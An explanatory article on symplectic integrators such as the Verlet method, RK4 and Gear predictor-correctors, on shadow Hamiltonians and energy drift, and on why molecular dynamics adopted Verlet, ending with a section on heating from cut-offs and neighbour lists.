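# How symplectic integration became standard in molecular dynamics and solar-system simulation

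## What makes an integrator symplectic, and why does it matter over long runs?

A computer simulation of atoms or planets starts from a list of positions and velocities and works out where everything will be later. By Newton's second law, each body's acceleration is the force on it divided by its mass. The resulting equations can be solved on paper for two bodies under gravity, but not for eight planets or a few hundred atoms, so a program advances the positions and velocities in small jumps of time. The length of one jump is the time step, written h below, and the rule for computing each new set of positions and velocities from the last is the integrator.

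Symplectic integrators are rules for advancing a simulation in time that preserve a geometric property of Newtonian motion. Molecular dynamics, which simulates liquids, crystals and proteins atom by atom, mostly uses a symplectic integrator called the Verlet method. Planetary dynamics, which follows the solar system over millions or billions of years, adopted another, the Wisdom–Holman map, which moves each planet along an exact Kepler orbit between small kicks from the other planets. The usual explanation for both choices is that an isolated planetary system or molecule keeps its total energy, while many ordinary integrators slowly add or remove energy.

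Most of the computing time goes into calculating forces. Every atom exerts a force on every other, so a thousand atoms make 499,500 pairs, and the program has to work through all of them, or at least the close ones, each time it needs fresh forces. One such pass is called a force evaluation. Because force evaluations usually take much longer than the rest of the arithmetic, a fair comparison gives two integrators the same number of them, even if that means the integrators take different numbers of steps.

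Simulations of atoms usually use a time step of one femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), so a microsecond of motion takes a billion steps. A billion years of planetary motion at four days a step takes about ninety billion steps.

Each step leaves a small truncation error, because the forces change during the step and the integrator samples them only once or a few times. Numerical analysts rank integrators by how fast this error shrinks with the step size h. For a method of order r, the error of a single step scales as h to the power r+1, and the error at a fixed later time as h to the power r. This ranking is useful for short runs but can mislead badly for long ones. If every step raises the energy by one part in ten billion, the energy grows by a factor of 2.7 after ten billion steps. If instead the errors change sign and cancel over each vibration or orbit, the energy at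 the last step is about as accurate as it was at the hundredth. The steady rise or fall is called energy drift, and the second case is a bounded oscillation. The two cannot be told apart by the size of the error per step.

### Three integrators written out

A particle of mass m at position q has momentum p (mass times velocity) and is subject to a force F(q). Its total energy, written as a function of position and momentum, is the Hamiltonian, H = p²/2m + U(q), where U is the potential energy. In the equations of motion that follow from H, position changes at the rate p/m and momentum changes at the rate F(q), which is minus the slope of U.

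Forward Euler takes both rates at the start of the step and holds them fixed for its whole length:

> qₙ₊₁ = qₙ + h pₙ/m, and pₙ₊₁ = pₙ + h F(qₙ)

It needs one force evaluation per step and has order 1.

The Verlet method has order 2 for the same price, and it comes in several forms. The position form replaces the acceleration in Newton's law by a difference of three successive positions:

> qₙ₊₁ = 2qₙ − qₙ₋₁ + h² F(qₙ)/m

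No velocity appears in it at all. The leapfrog form brings the momentum back, but at the half-steps, so that positions and momenta jump over one another in time:

> pₙ₊½ = pₙ₋½ + h F(qₙ), then qₙ₊₁ = qₙ + h pₙ₊½/m

Velocity Verlet cuts the kick from the force into two halves, and so has position and momentum at the same instant:

> half kick: p′ = pₙ + (h/2) F(qₙ)
>
> drift: qₙ₊₁ = qₙ + h p′/m
>
> half kick: pₙ₊₁ = p′ + (h/2) F(qₙ₊₁)

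Velocity Verlet still needs only one force evaluation per step, because the force at the end of one step is reused at the start of the next. With matching starting values, all these forms give the same positions. In *Geometric numerical integration illustrated by the Störmer–Verlet method*, Hairer, Lubich and Wanner (2003) call the leapfrog form the most economical to compute and numerically more stable than the position form.

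Classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta, or RK4, is a standard general-purpose integrator. Write y for the pair (q, p) and f(y) for the pair of rates (p/m, F(q)). RK4 samples the rates at the start of the step, twice near its middle and once near its end:

> k₁ = f(yₙ), k₂ = f(yₙ + h k₁/2), k₃ = f(yₙ + h k₂/2), k₄ = f(yₙ + h k₃)
>
> yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + (h/6)(k₁ + 2k₂ + 2k₃ + k₄)

That makes four force evaluations per step and order 4. By the usual ranking it is far better than Verlet.

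### Area in the plane of position and momentum

A weight on a spring, with unit mass and angular frequency 1, is simple enough to check by hand. If q is its displacement from rest and p is its momentum, the force is −q and the energy is (p² + q²)/2. In the plane with axes q and p, the exact motion traces a circle once every 2π units of time.

Multiplying out the two formulas shows that one Euler step turns q² + p² into (1 + h²)(q² + p²). At h = 0.1, the energy grows by one per cent per step, and after 1,000 steps it has grown about 21,000-fold. A smaller step only delays this growth, so at h = 0.001 the energy reaches roughly the same multiple at time 10,000 instead of time 100.

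The exact motion of the spring carries a small patch of starting points in this plane round the circle without changing the patch's area. For other Hamiltonians with one position and one momentum, the patch may stretch and curl, but its area stays the same. An integrator is symplectic if its step also has this property for every Hamiltonian system. With many particles, there is one such plane for each coordinate and its momentum. The conserved quantity is the sum of the areas that a two-dimensional patch projects onto these planes, each counted as positive or negative according to its orientation.

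Velocity Verlet passes the test almost by inspection. The first half kick moves every point of the patch vertically, by an amount that depends only on its q. This is a shear, like pushing a pack of cards sideways, and a shear leaves area alone. The drift is a shear in the horizontal direction, and the last half kick is vertical again. For the spring one can also write out the whole step:

> qₙ₊₁ = (1 − h²/2) qₙ + h pₙ
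>
> pₙ₊₁ = −(h − h³/4) qₙ + (1 − h²/2) pₙ

The determinant of these coefficients is the factor by which the step multiplies areas. It equals (1 − h²/2)² + h(h − h³/4), which simplifies to 1 for every h.

With a single coordinate, a kick is symplectic for any force that depends only on position. With several coordinates, the force must also be conservative, meaning that it is the negative gradient of a potential energy. Otherwise the kick still preserves total volume but not the areas that a symplectic map must preserve. *Geometric integrators and the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo method* (Bou-Rabee and Sanz-Serna, 2017) gives the general rule that a method built from separate pieces of motion is symplectic when each piece is Hamiltonian, and that there is no reason to expect this when the pieces are not.

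Euler's determinant for the spring is 1 + h², the same factor that multiplies the energy, and Bou-Rabee and Sanz-Serna connect this growth in area with the outward spiral of the computed points. They also state that no explicit Runge–Kutta method is symplectic, which rules out RK4. For the spring, one RK4 step multiplies both area and energy by

> 1 − h⁶/72 + h⁸/576

For small h this is extremely close to 1. But it is below 1 at every step, so the losses never cancel.

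People want an integrator to conserve energy, but Bou-Rabee and Sanz-Serna report that, for realistic problems, it cannot conserve both energy and area. Common practice is to require symplecticity and accept a small energy error, which is a good tradeoff because the error stays small.

### The shadow Hamiltonian

For the spring one can see exactly how. Velocity Verlet does not conserve p² + q², but it does conserve

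> p² + (1 − h²/4) q²

with no error at all apart from roundoff, the error that comes from keeping a finite number of digits. The computed points therefore lie on an ellipse that is very nearly the true circle. At h = 0.1 the coefficient of q² is 0.9975. A run that starts at q = 1 and p = 0 has an energy that dips by at most 0.25% and comes back, twice in each oscillation, for as long as anyone cares to continue.

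That ellipse is an energy contour of a slightly different spring. The general result has the same form: a symplectic integrator with a small fixed step follows, very nearly, the exact motion of a slightly altered energy function, its shadow Hamiltonian. For the Verlet method the alteration begins with terms in h². Toxvaerd (2023), in *Discrete Molecular Dynamics*, gives them for particles of equal mass as

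> (h²/12) v·Jv − (h²/24m) |F|²

where v stands for the velocities, F for the forces and J for the table of second derivatives of the potential energy. For the unit spring this is h²p²/12 − h²q²/24. Added to the ordinary energy it gives the ratio 1 − h²/4 between the two coefficients, up to terms in h⁴.

Non-symplectic integrators have altered equations too. Bou-Rabee and Sanz-Serna work them out for Euler on the same spring: position changes at the rate p + hq/2, and momentum at the rate −q + hp/2. The extra terms act like friction with the wrong sign and make the radius grow at the rate h/2. No Hamiltonian generates such terms. With a symplectic integrator, the altered equations still come from a Hamiltonian, so their solutions conserve it.

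Hairer and colleagues give the precise statement for the Verlet method. After time t the energy error is at most

> C h² + C_N hᴺ t, for times up to h⁻ᴺ

for any positive whole number N one likes, with constants that do not depend on t or h. The first term is the bounded oscillation. The second is a possible drift, and since N is free, it is smaller than any fixed power of h. If the Hamiltonian is analytic (equal to its own Taylor series near every point), the possible drift is exponentially small in 1/h.

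The theorem requires smooth forces, because C_N depends on derivatives of the Hamiltonian up to order N+1 in the region the trajectory passes through. A force that jumps at a cut-off distance does not qualify. The theorem also requires a fixed step. Each value of h has its own shadow Hamiltonian, as the formula for the ellipse shows, so a program that keeps changing its step keeps moving from one ellipse to another, and nothing in the theorem prevents those moves from adding up.

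Finally, the step size h has to be small compared with the period of the fastest vibration in the system. Hairer and colleagues note that molecular dynamics routinely takes frequency times step size to be about 1/2, where the "exponentially small" terms are no longer small and the argument no longer applies. In *Important Aspects of Geometric Numerical Integration*, Hairer says the same of highly oscillatory systems in general and describes a different tool, the modulated Fourier expansion, which gives much of the same insight when the fast vibrations come from a linear part of the equations.

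Whether a shadow Hamiltonian exists for real molecules is therefore partly an empirical question. Toxvaerd tested this in a simulated liquid of 2,048 particles with Lennard-Jones forces, a common model of simple fluids such as argon. The ordinary energy fluctuated from step to step, and adding the h² correction cut the fluctuation about a hundredfold. This is good evidence that the shadow energy exists at a step size used in practice. However, the plotted run covers only 150 steps, and Toxvaerd writes that a shadow Hamiltonian "most likely" exists for such systems.

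### How large the step may be

The same ellipse gives the Verlet method's stability limit. When h passes 2, the coefficient 1 − h²/4 becomes negative, the ellipse turns into a hyperbola, and the computed points run off along it. At h = 2 exactly the growth is slower but still there. For a spring of frequency ω the condition is

> ωh < 2

The error grows very quickly once the step size h exceeds the stability limit. Bou-Rabee and Sanz-Serna ran the unit spring at h = π and found a relative error of about 46 after one period and about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ after ten.

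In a system with many vibrations, the fastest one limits the step size, even if it hardly affects the result. Bou-Rabee and Sanz-Serna illustrate this with two independent springs of frequencies 1 and 100, where the fast one moves only a hundredth as far. A step of about 0.2 would be accurate enough, but stability requires one of less than 0.02, so the run takes about ten times as many steps as it would need for accuracy alone.

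*Numerical integrators for the Hybrid Monte Carlo method* (2014) reports that the Verlet method's stability limit of 2 per force evaluation is the highest possible among explicit integrators that alternate kicks and drifts in the same way, and that the high-order methods in the literature have much lower limits. RK4, which is not of that type, keeps its energy factor below 1 as long as h is less than √8, about 2.83, but each step takes four force evaluations, so its limit per evaluation is about 0.71.

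### The same spring at equal cost

Each integrator gets 100,000 force evaluations to cover a time of 10,000, about 1,600 oscillations. Euler and Verlet can then use h = 0.1, while RK4 has to use h = 0.4. The outcome follows from the formulas above and the angle through which each integrator turns the point per step.

| Integrator | Step h | Number of steps | Final energy, as a multiple of the true energy | Error in phase |
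|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward Euler | 0.1 | 100,000 | about 10⁴³² | 33 radians behind |
| RK4 | 0.4 | 25,000 | 0.25 | 2.0 radians behind |
| Velocity Verlet | 0.1 | 100,000 | between 0.9975 and 1 | 4.2 radians ahead |

RK4 has lost about three quarters of the energy, although each step removes only about 0.006% of it. A single Verlet step can change the energy by as much as 0.025%, but these errors reverse sign every quarter of an oscillation and largely cancel, while RK4's errors always have the same sign and accumulate.

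RK4 is the better choice for a problem that ends by about time 18, nearly three oscillations into this run, because until then its energy error stays below Verlet's worst value. Its drift also falls steeply as the step shrinks. At h = 0.2, with twice the computation, the energy loss over the full run is about 4%, and at h = 0.1, with four times the computation, it is 0.14%. High order can push the drift below any level that matters for a run of known length, but the drift continues, so a longer run either loses more energy or needs a smaller step.

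A spring is an easy test because its equations are linear. Hairer and colleagues compare the Verlet method with Runge's explicit midpoint rule for a planet on an ellipse of eccentricity 0.6. The first step is identical and the orbits stay close at first, but then the Runge orbit deteriorates while the Verlet orbit keeps its shape. Both methods have the same order, so order can't explain the difference. *Examples and Numerical Experiments*, the first chapter of a textbook by the same three mathematicians, adds a small crystal of seven argon atoms. Forward Euler gave a useless energy curve even with a step of half a femtosecond. Verlet, with the same amount of computation per step, gave a bounded curve at 40 and 80 femtoseconds, and halving the step cut the error by a factor of four, as expected for a second-order method. Euler is a weak method, so outperforming it proves little about the high-order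 methods that specialists actually had to choose from.

### Good energy, wrong place

The last column of the table is less favorable to Verlet. The shadow spring is slightly too stiff, so it oscillates slightly too fast. Toxvaerd gives the computed frequency for the unit spring as arccos(1 − h²/2)/h, which at h = 0.1 is 1.00042 instead of 1. By time 10,000 the computed weight is 4.2 radians ahead, about two thirds of an oscillation. In the plane of position and momentum, it is then about 1.7 radii from where it should be, and the maximum possible is 2. The RK4 point has lost three quarters of its energy but is only 1.3 radii off. Neither run usefully predicts where the weight is, but judging them by position alone would favor RK4.

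In regular (integrable) motion, a symplectic integrator's position error normally grows even when its energy error does not. *Splitting methods with complex coefficients* (2010) shows this for the oscillator. With a small enough step, ordinary splitting methods, including Verlet, keep the average energy error constant for all time, while the position error grows in proportion to time. This linear growth is an advantage, since Hairer and colleagues show that a general integrator's error grows as the square of time for regular motion. In their test on a planet's orbit, the Verlet method kept the angular momentum exactly constant and the energy free of drift, but the ellipse turned steadily, which the true ellipse does not do.

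A simulation can also keep the total energy bounded while distributing it wrongly within the system. *Examples and Numerical Experiments* reports this for a chain of stiff and soft springs, with frequency times step size equal to 1.5, within the stability limit. The total energy remained bounded over very long times, but the energy in the stiff springs, which stays close to 1 in the true motion, had the wrong average.

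In chaotic motion, position error grows exponentially instead of linearly. The same chapter describes a model of a star moving in a galaxy at two energies, one where the motion is nearly regular and one where it is chaotic. In the chaotic case, the position error grew exponentially with every integrator tried, including Verlet, whose energy error stays bounded. Forward Euler performed worst.

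## Why did molecular dynamics settle on the Verlet method?

In 1967 the French physicist Loup Verlet proposed the method that now bears his name as one of several ways to save computer time. By the 1980s textbook authors were recommending it partly for its energy conservation. The symplectic explanation reached molecular dynamics in the 1990s, when most people in the field already used the method. This order differs from the usual story, in which simulators gave up high-order integrators because energy drift was heating their liquids and proteins.

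### Liquid argon in 1964 and 1967

In the 1950s Berni Alder and Thomas Wainwright, at Livermore in California, ran the earliest molecular dynamics simulations. They simulated hard spheres, which move in straight lines until they collide, so their program could jump from one collision to the next without using a time step. But real atoms attract and repel each other continuously. Alder and Wainwright wrote in 1957 that including realistic forces was feasible but would slow the calculation considerably, partly because the force changes so fast when particles come close together.

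Aneesur Rahman, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, went ahead with realistic forces in 1964. He followed 864 argon atoms at 94.4 K, with Lennard-Jones forces between them, for 780 steps of ten femtoseconds each. His integrator was a predictor–corrector method, which guesses the new positions, computes the forces there and then uses those forces to improve the guess. With x for position, v for velocity and a for acceleration, it reads

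> predict: x̄ₙ₊₁ = xₙ₋₁ + 2h vₙ
>
> correct: vₙ₊₁ = vₙ + (h/2)(aₙ + āₙ₊₁), then xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + (h/2)(vₙ + vₙ₊₁)

where ā is the acceleration at the predicted position. Its order is 2, the same as Verlet's. Rahman found that a second pass through the correction, with forces from the improved positions, gave slightly better precision, and he used two passes for his published results. Each pass needs its own force evaluation. One cycle took 45 seconds on his computer, so the 780 steps needed nearly ten hours at the very least.

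Verlet read Rahman's paper around the time he left Paris for a year in New York, where he had access to a powerful new computer. According to *Computer Meets Theoretical Physics* (2020), a history of molecular simulation by Battimelli, Ciccotti and Greco, he too simulated 864 Lennard-Jones atoms with a step of about ten femtoseconds, but over a range of temperatures and densities, which called for many runs. In his 1967 paper he introduced the position form of the Verlet method, with a single force evaluation per step, and the neighbour list, both of which reduced the computation each run needed.

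A system of 864 atoms has 372,816 pairs, most of them too far apart to matter. Simulators therefore ignore the force beyond a cut-off distance, but a naive program still has to measure every distance at every step to find out which pairs to ignore. Verlet's program kept a list of the pairs closer than a radius somewhat larger than the cut-off and checked only those. *Introduction to molecular dynamics* (2015), a set of lecture notes from Helsinki, states that for this to be safe, the margin between the two radii must exceed the distance a typical atom travels before the program rebuilds the list.

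Battimelli and his co-authors estimate that the list cut computing time by a factor of 4 to 20. Going from Rahman's two force evaluations per step to one cuts it by at most a factor of two, so most of the speed-up in 1967 came from the list. In a memoir published in 2007, Verlet recalled suggesting the algorithm "among other procedures to speed up the calculations" and called it simple, stable and accurate. A recollection published forty years later is weak evidence of his exact motives. Still, he did not mention an earlier method that had overheated.

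Verlet did have a reason to care about energy conservation. In the same year, he, Joel Lebowitz and Jerome Percus showed how to calculate a liquid's specific heat from the fluctuations of its kinetic energy in a simulation at constant total energy. Energy drift from the integrator would have spoiled that measurement.

Verlet returned to the science faculty at Orsay, near Paris, in 1966 and rewrote his program for the computer there. Levesque and Hansen (2018), in *The origin of computational statistical mechanics in France*, describe Orsay as the place where molecular simulation first flourished in Europe before spreading to other countries. Both men belonged to Verlet's group, which also worked with leading simulation researchers in the United States and Britain, including Alder and Rahman. Newcomers who learned the subject from these people also learned the Verlet method. In 2023, Toxvaerd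 wrote that almost all molecular dynamics uses it.

The rule was very old. In the first proposition of the *Principia* (1687), Newton let a body move in a straight line for a fixed time, gave it a sudden impulse towards a centre of force, and repeated this. Toxvaerd identifies this procedure as the Verlet method. The astronomer Jean-Baptiste Delambre published the method in the 1790s. The Norwegian mathematician Carl Störmer used it in 1907, and Tournès (1998) counts him among several people who independently arrived at the wider family of multistep methods. Verlet helped to correct the attribution by citing both Delambre and Störmer in *Molecular dynamics and time reversibility*, which he and Levesque published in 1993.

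### How a Gear predictor–corrector works

The Verlet method's serious competitors were predictor–correctors of higher order than Rahman's. In 1962 Arnold Nordsieck described how to store a trajectory as a set of derivatives at the current time, and C. William Gear's 1971 textbook supplied the coefficients that people in molecular dynamics came to use. Predictor–correctors remained in use after Verlet's paper. Rahman and Frank Stillinger used one for their 1971 simulation of 216 water molecules, one of the best-known simulations of the period, and explained it in an appendix.

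The five-value version of Gear's method keeps the position, velocity, acceleration, and third and fourth time derivatives of every atom. Each step has three stages. First the program extrapolates all five quantities to the new time with a Taylor series, as if no new information existed. Then it computes the forces at the predicted positions. These give a new acceleration, which differs from the predicted one by some amount Δa. Finally it spreads this discrepancy over all five quantities:

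> position: add (19/240) h² Δa
>
> velocity: add (3/8) h Δa
>
> acceleration: add Δa
>
> third derivative: add (3/2) Δa/h
>
> fourth derivative: add Δa/h²

Gear chose such coefficients for the best combination of accuracy and stability. The program can repeat the correction, but each repeat needs another force evaluation. Simulators normally make one correction and occasionally two, according to Junquera's *Molecular dynamics in different ensembles*, a set of lecture slides that reproduces pages from Michael Allen and Dominic Tildesley's 1987 textbook. With one correction, Gear's method needs one force evaluation per step, the same as Verlet's.

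The Verlet and Gear methods are also closely related. Allen and Tildesley point out that the three-value version of Gear's method, which stores only position, velocity and acceleration, is velocity Verlet. So the practical choice was between this version and those that store more derivatives to get a smaller error per step. Those versions are not symplectic, but hardly anyone in the field was asking about that in 1971.

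### Gear and Verlet on the same spring

The unit spring from the previous section shows what the extra derivatives buy. Working through the five corrections for this spring, one finds that each Gear step multiplies the energy by about

> 1 + 3h⁶/40

The error always has the same sign, so the spring gains energy, though very slowly when h is small. The table shows both methods up to time 10,000, or about 1,600 oscillations. Each uses one force evaluation per step.

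| Step h | Steps per oscillation | Verlet: largest energy error | Gear: energy error at the end | Verlet: phase error | Gear: phase error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 126 | −0.06% | +0.02% | 1.0 radian ahead | 0.00001 radians behind |
| 0.1 | 63 | −0.25% | +0.74% | 4.2 radians ahead | 0.0006 radians behind |
| 0.2 | 31 | −1% | +26% | 17 radians ahead | 0.04 radians behind |
| 0.4 | 16 | −4% | about 470 times the true energy | 68 radians ahead | 2.2 radians behind |

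Gear's method does far better than RK4, which lost three quarters of the energy with the same amount of computation. With 126 steps per oscillation, it beats Verlet on both energy and position, at least until time 10,000. With 63 steps, it still places the weight thousands of times more accurately than Verlet, and its energy error stays below Verlet's worst value for about the first 540 oscillations. At longer steps, its energy drift becomes the larger error. Over a fixed time, this drift grows as the fifth power of the step h, so doubling the step multiplies it by about 32 but multiplies Verlet's energy error by only four.

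Rahman found that the motions of his argon atoms were strongest at an angular frequency of about 3 × 10¹² per second. With his step of ten femtoseconds, frequency times step size is about 0.03, which would put argon above the top row of the table. A spring of that frequency would need more than three million Gear steps before its drift exceeded Verlet's ordinary fluctuation. Atoms in a liquid change direction more abruptly than a spring does, because they repel each other steeply when they collide. But even at five times the frequency, the drift would take nearly 7,000 steps to exceed Verlet's fluctuation, and Rahman's run had only 780. It therefore seems unlikely that drift forced anyone to abandon high-order methods in the argon simulations of the 1960s.

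However, this version of Gear's method could not be used for molecules with chemical bonds, such as proteins, at the usual step size. That step size multiplied by the angular frequency of the fastest vibration is 1/2. With steps that long, the energy of a single spring doubles in about 850 Gear steps, or 68 vibrations, while Verlet's energy error stays at around 6%.

At shorter steps, however, the ranking changed. In 1977, ten years after Verlet's paper, two leading specialists, Wilfred van Gunsteren and Herman Berendsen, compared integrators on a protein model with 454 atoms. Gear's method did best when the bonds were free to vibrate, and it was comparable to Verlet's when they held the bond lengths fixed. The table suggests a likely reason, which is that vibrating bonds need short steps for the motion to be accurate at all, and high order helps most at short steps. These results are the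 clearest evidence against the idea that high-order integrators failed and Verlet's rescued the field.

### What favoured Verlet

The Gear method's greatest advantage was its accuracy in position, but in a liquid most of that accuracy is soon lost because the atoms' motion is chaotic. Toxvaerd, Heilmann and Dyre (2012), in *Energy conservation in molecular dynamics simulations of classical systems*, measured how quickly roundoff alone destroys it. They simulated a liquid of 2,000 Lennard-Jones atoms with the Verlet method, then reversed time and tried to retrace its path. Without roundoff the atoms would have returned exactly, because the method is time-reversible. In double precision (about sixteen digits), the backward path no longer resembled the forward one after about 1,500 steps. An integrator with a thousandth of Verlet's truncation error would follow the true path only a little longer,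 because the error grows exponentially.

Allen and Tildesley concluded that a simulation has to follow the atoms' true motion closely only for as long as they stay correlated with their starting state, which is long enough to measure properties such as diffusion. After that, it only has to produce typical states with the right total energy. They therefore gave energy conservation "primary importance", and reported that the Verlet method conserved energy well even with long time steps. In simulations of liquid argon, the total energy fluctuated by about 0.01% of the depth of the potential well between two atoms. For ordinary simulations of atoms, they judged the Verlet methods simpler than Gear's and better at conserving energy.

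By 1987, energy conservation was an explicit reason to prefer Verlet, which supports one part of the usual story. A leading textbook gave that reason from experience, without relying on the theory of symplectic integrators. But it also said that a general-purpose Gear method was probably more convenient for rotating rigid molecules and for several special techniques in which velocities enter the equations of motion. Someone simulating rigid water in the 1980s could therefore follow the best advice available and still use a non-symplectic integrator.

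Verlet also saved computing time, mainly by allowing longer steps. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare rate an integrator's own speed and memory use as not very important, but a long step as very important, because it means fewer force evaluations for the same stretch of time. The lower half of the spring table shows how much more slowly Verlet deteriorates as the step grows. Verlet also needed only one force evaluation per step, compared with two passes for Rahman's method and four evaluations for RK4, though Gear's method with a single correction also needed only one.

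Memory is unlikely to have decided the choice except for the largest systems, though people often mention it. The Verlet method stores nine numbers per atom, three coordinates each for the present position, the previous position and the acceleration. The Gear program that Junquera prints stores eighteen. For 864 atoms, that is 7,776 numbers against 15,552. But a neighbour list for the same liquid, with an outer radius of 2.7 atomic diameters, has over 28,000 entries, so a computer that had enough memory for Verlet's list probably had enough for Gear's derivatives.

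Another common argument for the Verlet method is that forces in simulations can be rough. Gear's method extrapolates from third and fourth derivatives, which helps only if the force is smooth enough to have them. With a simple cut-off, the force jumps whenever a pair of atoms crosses the cut-off distance. According to the correction formulas, if one force is wrong by a small amount ε, Gear's method predicts accelerations that are wrong by 3ε, −3ε and ε over the next three steps, after which the disturbance is gone from the predictions. The Verlet method stores no such derivatives, so it applies the wrong force only once. Because the disturbance in Gear's method does not grow, rough forces don't make it fail, but they do take away much of the extra accuracy that justified the extra work.

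The Verlet method was particularly well suited to simulations with fixed bond lengths. In 1977 Jean-Paul Ryckaert, Giovanni Ciccotti and Berendsen published SHAKE, a procedure that holds bond lengths constant and so removes the fastest vibrations. The program first makes an ordinary Verlet step, ignoring the bonds. It then takes each bond in turn and moves its two atoms along the direction the bond had before the step until the length is right. Correcting one bond slightly changes the lengths of its neighbours, so the program repeats the process until all the lengths are right within a small tolerance. SHAKE is easy to add to the Verlet method because Verlet advances the positions in a single move. With Gear's method the program must also keep the stored derivatives consistent with the constraints, which is more awkward, though van Gunsteren and Berendsen's comparison shows that it was possible.

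The original position form handled velocities poorly. A program using it cannot calculate the velocity at one step until it knows the position at the next, and it loses precision by repeatedly adding a very small term to the difference between two large ones. The leapfrog form fixed only the loss of precision. Velocity Verlet, which William Swope, Hans Andersen and colleagues published in 1982, fixed both problems and still stores only nine numbers per atom. That removed one of the practical reasons for choosing Gear, since temperature and total energy both depend on the velocities.

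Molecular dynamics settled on Verlet more because it was convenient and allowed long time steps than because of any single failure of the alternatives. Each practical improvement made Verlet easier to use for molecules, while the main strength of Gear's method mattered little in chaotic systems. Energy drift also contributed because it limited how long Gear's time step could be.

### The explanation came later

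The mathematics existed before Verlet's paper, but in places where a chemist or a physicist studying liquids would not have looked. René de Vogelaere described integrators that preserve the symplectic structure in an unpublished 1956 report. Ronald Ruth reinvented the idea in 1983 for particle accelerators, where a beam circulates so many times that small systematic errors matter. Feng Kang and his group in Beijing developed a general theory from the mid-1980s, and Paul Channell and Clint Scovel published a broad account in 1990. In 1994, when the Verlet method had been in use for 27 years, Stephen Gray, Donald Noid and Bobby Sumpter tested a range of explicit symplectic integrators for molecular dynamics, including on a polyethylene chain of 1,000 units, and compared them with two popular non-symplectic integrators.

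Toxvaerd and his co-authors trace a second line of work on the altered equations that an integrator actually solves. In 1986, D. F. Griffiths and Jesús María Sanz-Serna proposed using such equations to study numerical methods. In 1994, Ernst Hairer gave general formulas for symplectic integrators and proved that the altered equations come from a Hamiltonian only if the integrator is symplectic. That same year, Toxvaerd introduced the term "shadow Hamiltonian" and tried to measure the shadow energy in a Lennard-Jones system. He estimated the correction from three successive sets of positions, but this reduced the fluctuations in the computed energy only by a factor of four.

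The 2012 test used the exact formula for the first correction, the h² term given in the previous section. For the 2,000-atom liquid, at a typical step size of about ten femtoseconds for argon, the correction made the energy a hundred times steadier, as in Toxvaerd's 2023 run. Toxvaerd and colleagues then varied the step size. The theory predicts that fluctuations in the ordinary energy are proportional to h², and those in the corrected energy to h⁴. Their measurements followed both laws over most of the range, and at the smallest steps the corrected energy was 10,000 times steadier than the ordinary energy. This is stronger evidence than the improvement at a single step size, because an adjustment that happened to cancel some noise would not be expected to follow the predicted power of h.

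At the smallest steps, the corrected energy deviated from the h⁴ law, and they traced this to the cut-off. Increasing the cut-off from 2.5 to 4.5 atomic diameters removed the deviation. The longer cut-off also increased roundoff about fivefold, because the program had to add up many more forces, so roundoff could not have caused the deviation.

They also ran the liquid for 100 million steps, about a microsecond for argon, to see whether the energy would stay constant. To make any drift easier to see, they cut the forces off at only 1.5 atomic diameters, which made the jump in the potential about twenty times larger, and compared different ways of smoothing it. They used the same symplectic integrator throughout, but without smoothing the energy drifted upwards. Making the first two derivatives of the potential continuous at the cut-off greatly reduced the drift but did not eliminate it. With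 four continuous derivatives, they saw no drift in double precision.

In single precision (about seven digits), even the smoothest version heated up. Roundoff acts like small random pushes, which tend to raise the energy because a liquid has many more states at high energy than at low energy. Levesque and Verlet had already removed this source of error in 1993 with a version of leapfrog that uses whole numbers. It retraces its path exactly when run backward, and they saw no long-term drift in its energy.

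These results suggest that switching to Verlet did not by itself end researchers' trouble with heating. Researchers traditionally cut the potential off at a fixed distance with no smoothing, which Toxvaerd and colleagues describe as known not to conserve energy. Early users of the Verlet method therefore had an integrator that could keep the energy steady for 100 million steps, but they often combined it with forces that prevented this.

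## Why can a molecular simulation still heat up or mislead with a symplectic integrator?

The theorem on energy drift applies to a program that computes smooth, conservative forces exactly and takes steps much shorter than the period of the fastest vibration. To save time, production programs ignore forces between distant atoms, reuse old neighbour lists, often round numbers to seven digits, and take steps fairly close to the stability limit. Each of these shortcuts can heat or cool the simulated material, and some distort it while its total energy looks normal.

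Simulators usually quote drift in kilojoules per mole per nanosecond for each atom, which is hard to judge until one converts it into a temperature. An atom in a solid or liquid takes up roughly 3k_B of energy per kelvin, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. Half of this is kinetic energy, and the other half is potential energy if the forces act like springs. In molar units 3k_B is 0.0249 kJ/mol per kelvin, so

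> heating in kelvin per ns = (drift per atom in kJ/mol per ns) / 0.0249

### Cut-offs and stale neighbour lists

When two atoms cross the cut-off distance during a step, the program applies the force between them either for the whole step or not at all. The resulting error in momentum can be as large as that force multiplied by the length of the step. Crossings happen at irregular moments, so these errors act like the small random pushes from roundoff.

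The problem is worse if the program applies the cut-off to whole molecules. Two water molecules can come into range, rotate as they attract each other, move out of range, and then rotate back to their original orientations with no force between them. They are back where they started, but the forces have done net work on them. Such a force is not conservative, so there is no Hamiltonian for a symplectic integrator to approximate.

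*On the use of multiple-time-step algorithms to save computing effort*, a 2021 comparison of ways to handle chemical bonds by Pechlaner, Oostenbrink and van Gunsteren, indicates how large the effect can be. They simulated 1,000 rigid water molecules for 20 picoseconds with a cut-off of 1.4 nanometres and no thermostat. The total energy rose by 0.10 to 0.13 kJ/mol per molecule per picosecond, about as fast with a step of 0.1 femtoseconds as with 5. At the lower rate, the conversion above gives a warming of 28 K over the run, close to the measured rise in kinetic energy, which was equivalent to 27 K.

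An energy drift that hardly depends on the time step is unlikely to come from the integrator. The cut-off is the likely cause, because when Pechlaner and colleagues simulated a 604-atom protein without one, using a 1-femtosecond time step, the whole protein lost only 0.002 kJ/mol per picosecond.

Smoother cut-offs largely solve this problem. According to the *Molecular Dynamics* chapter of the manual for GROMACS, a widely used simulation program, GROMACS shifts each pair potential so that it reaches zero at the cut-off. The force still jumps there, but the resulting drift is often too small to notice. Users can remove the jump by switching the force smoothly to zero.

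Neighbour lists cause a different error. GROMACS rebuilds its list at fixed intervals, so an unlisted pair occasionally comes within the cut-off before the next rebuild, and the program misses the force between them. To choose the margin between the list's radius and the cut-off, called the buffer, the program estimates how far atoms move while the list is in use. If two atoms of masses m₁ and m₂ move freely for a time t, the distance between them typically changes by

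> σ = t √(k_B T (1/m₁ + 1/m₂))

For a list that lasts 18 femtoseconds at 300 K, σ is 0.010 nanometres for two oxygen atoms and 0.040 nanometres for two hydrogens. The program estimates the energy error from σ and the shape of the potential at the cut-off, then looks for a buffer that keeps this error within a set tolerance.

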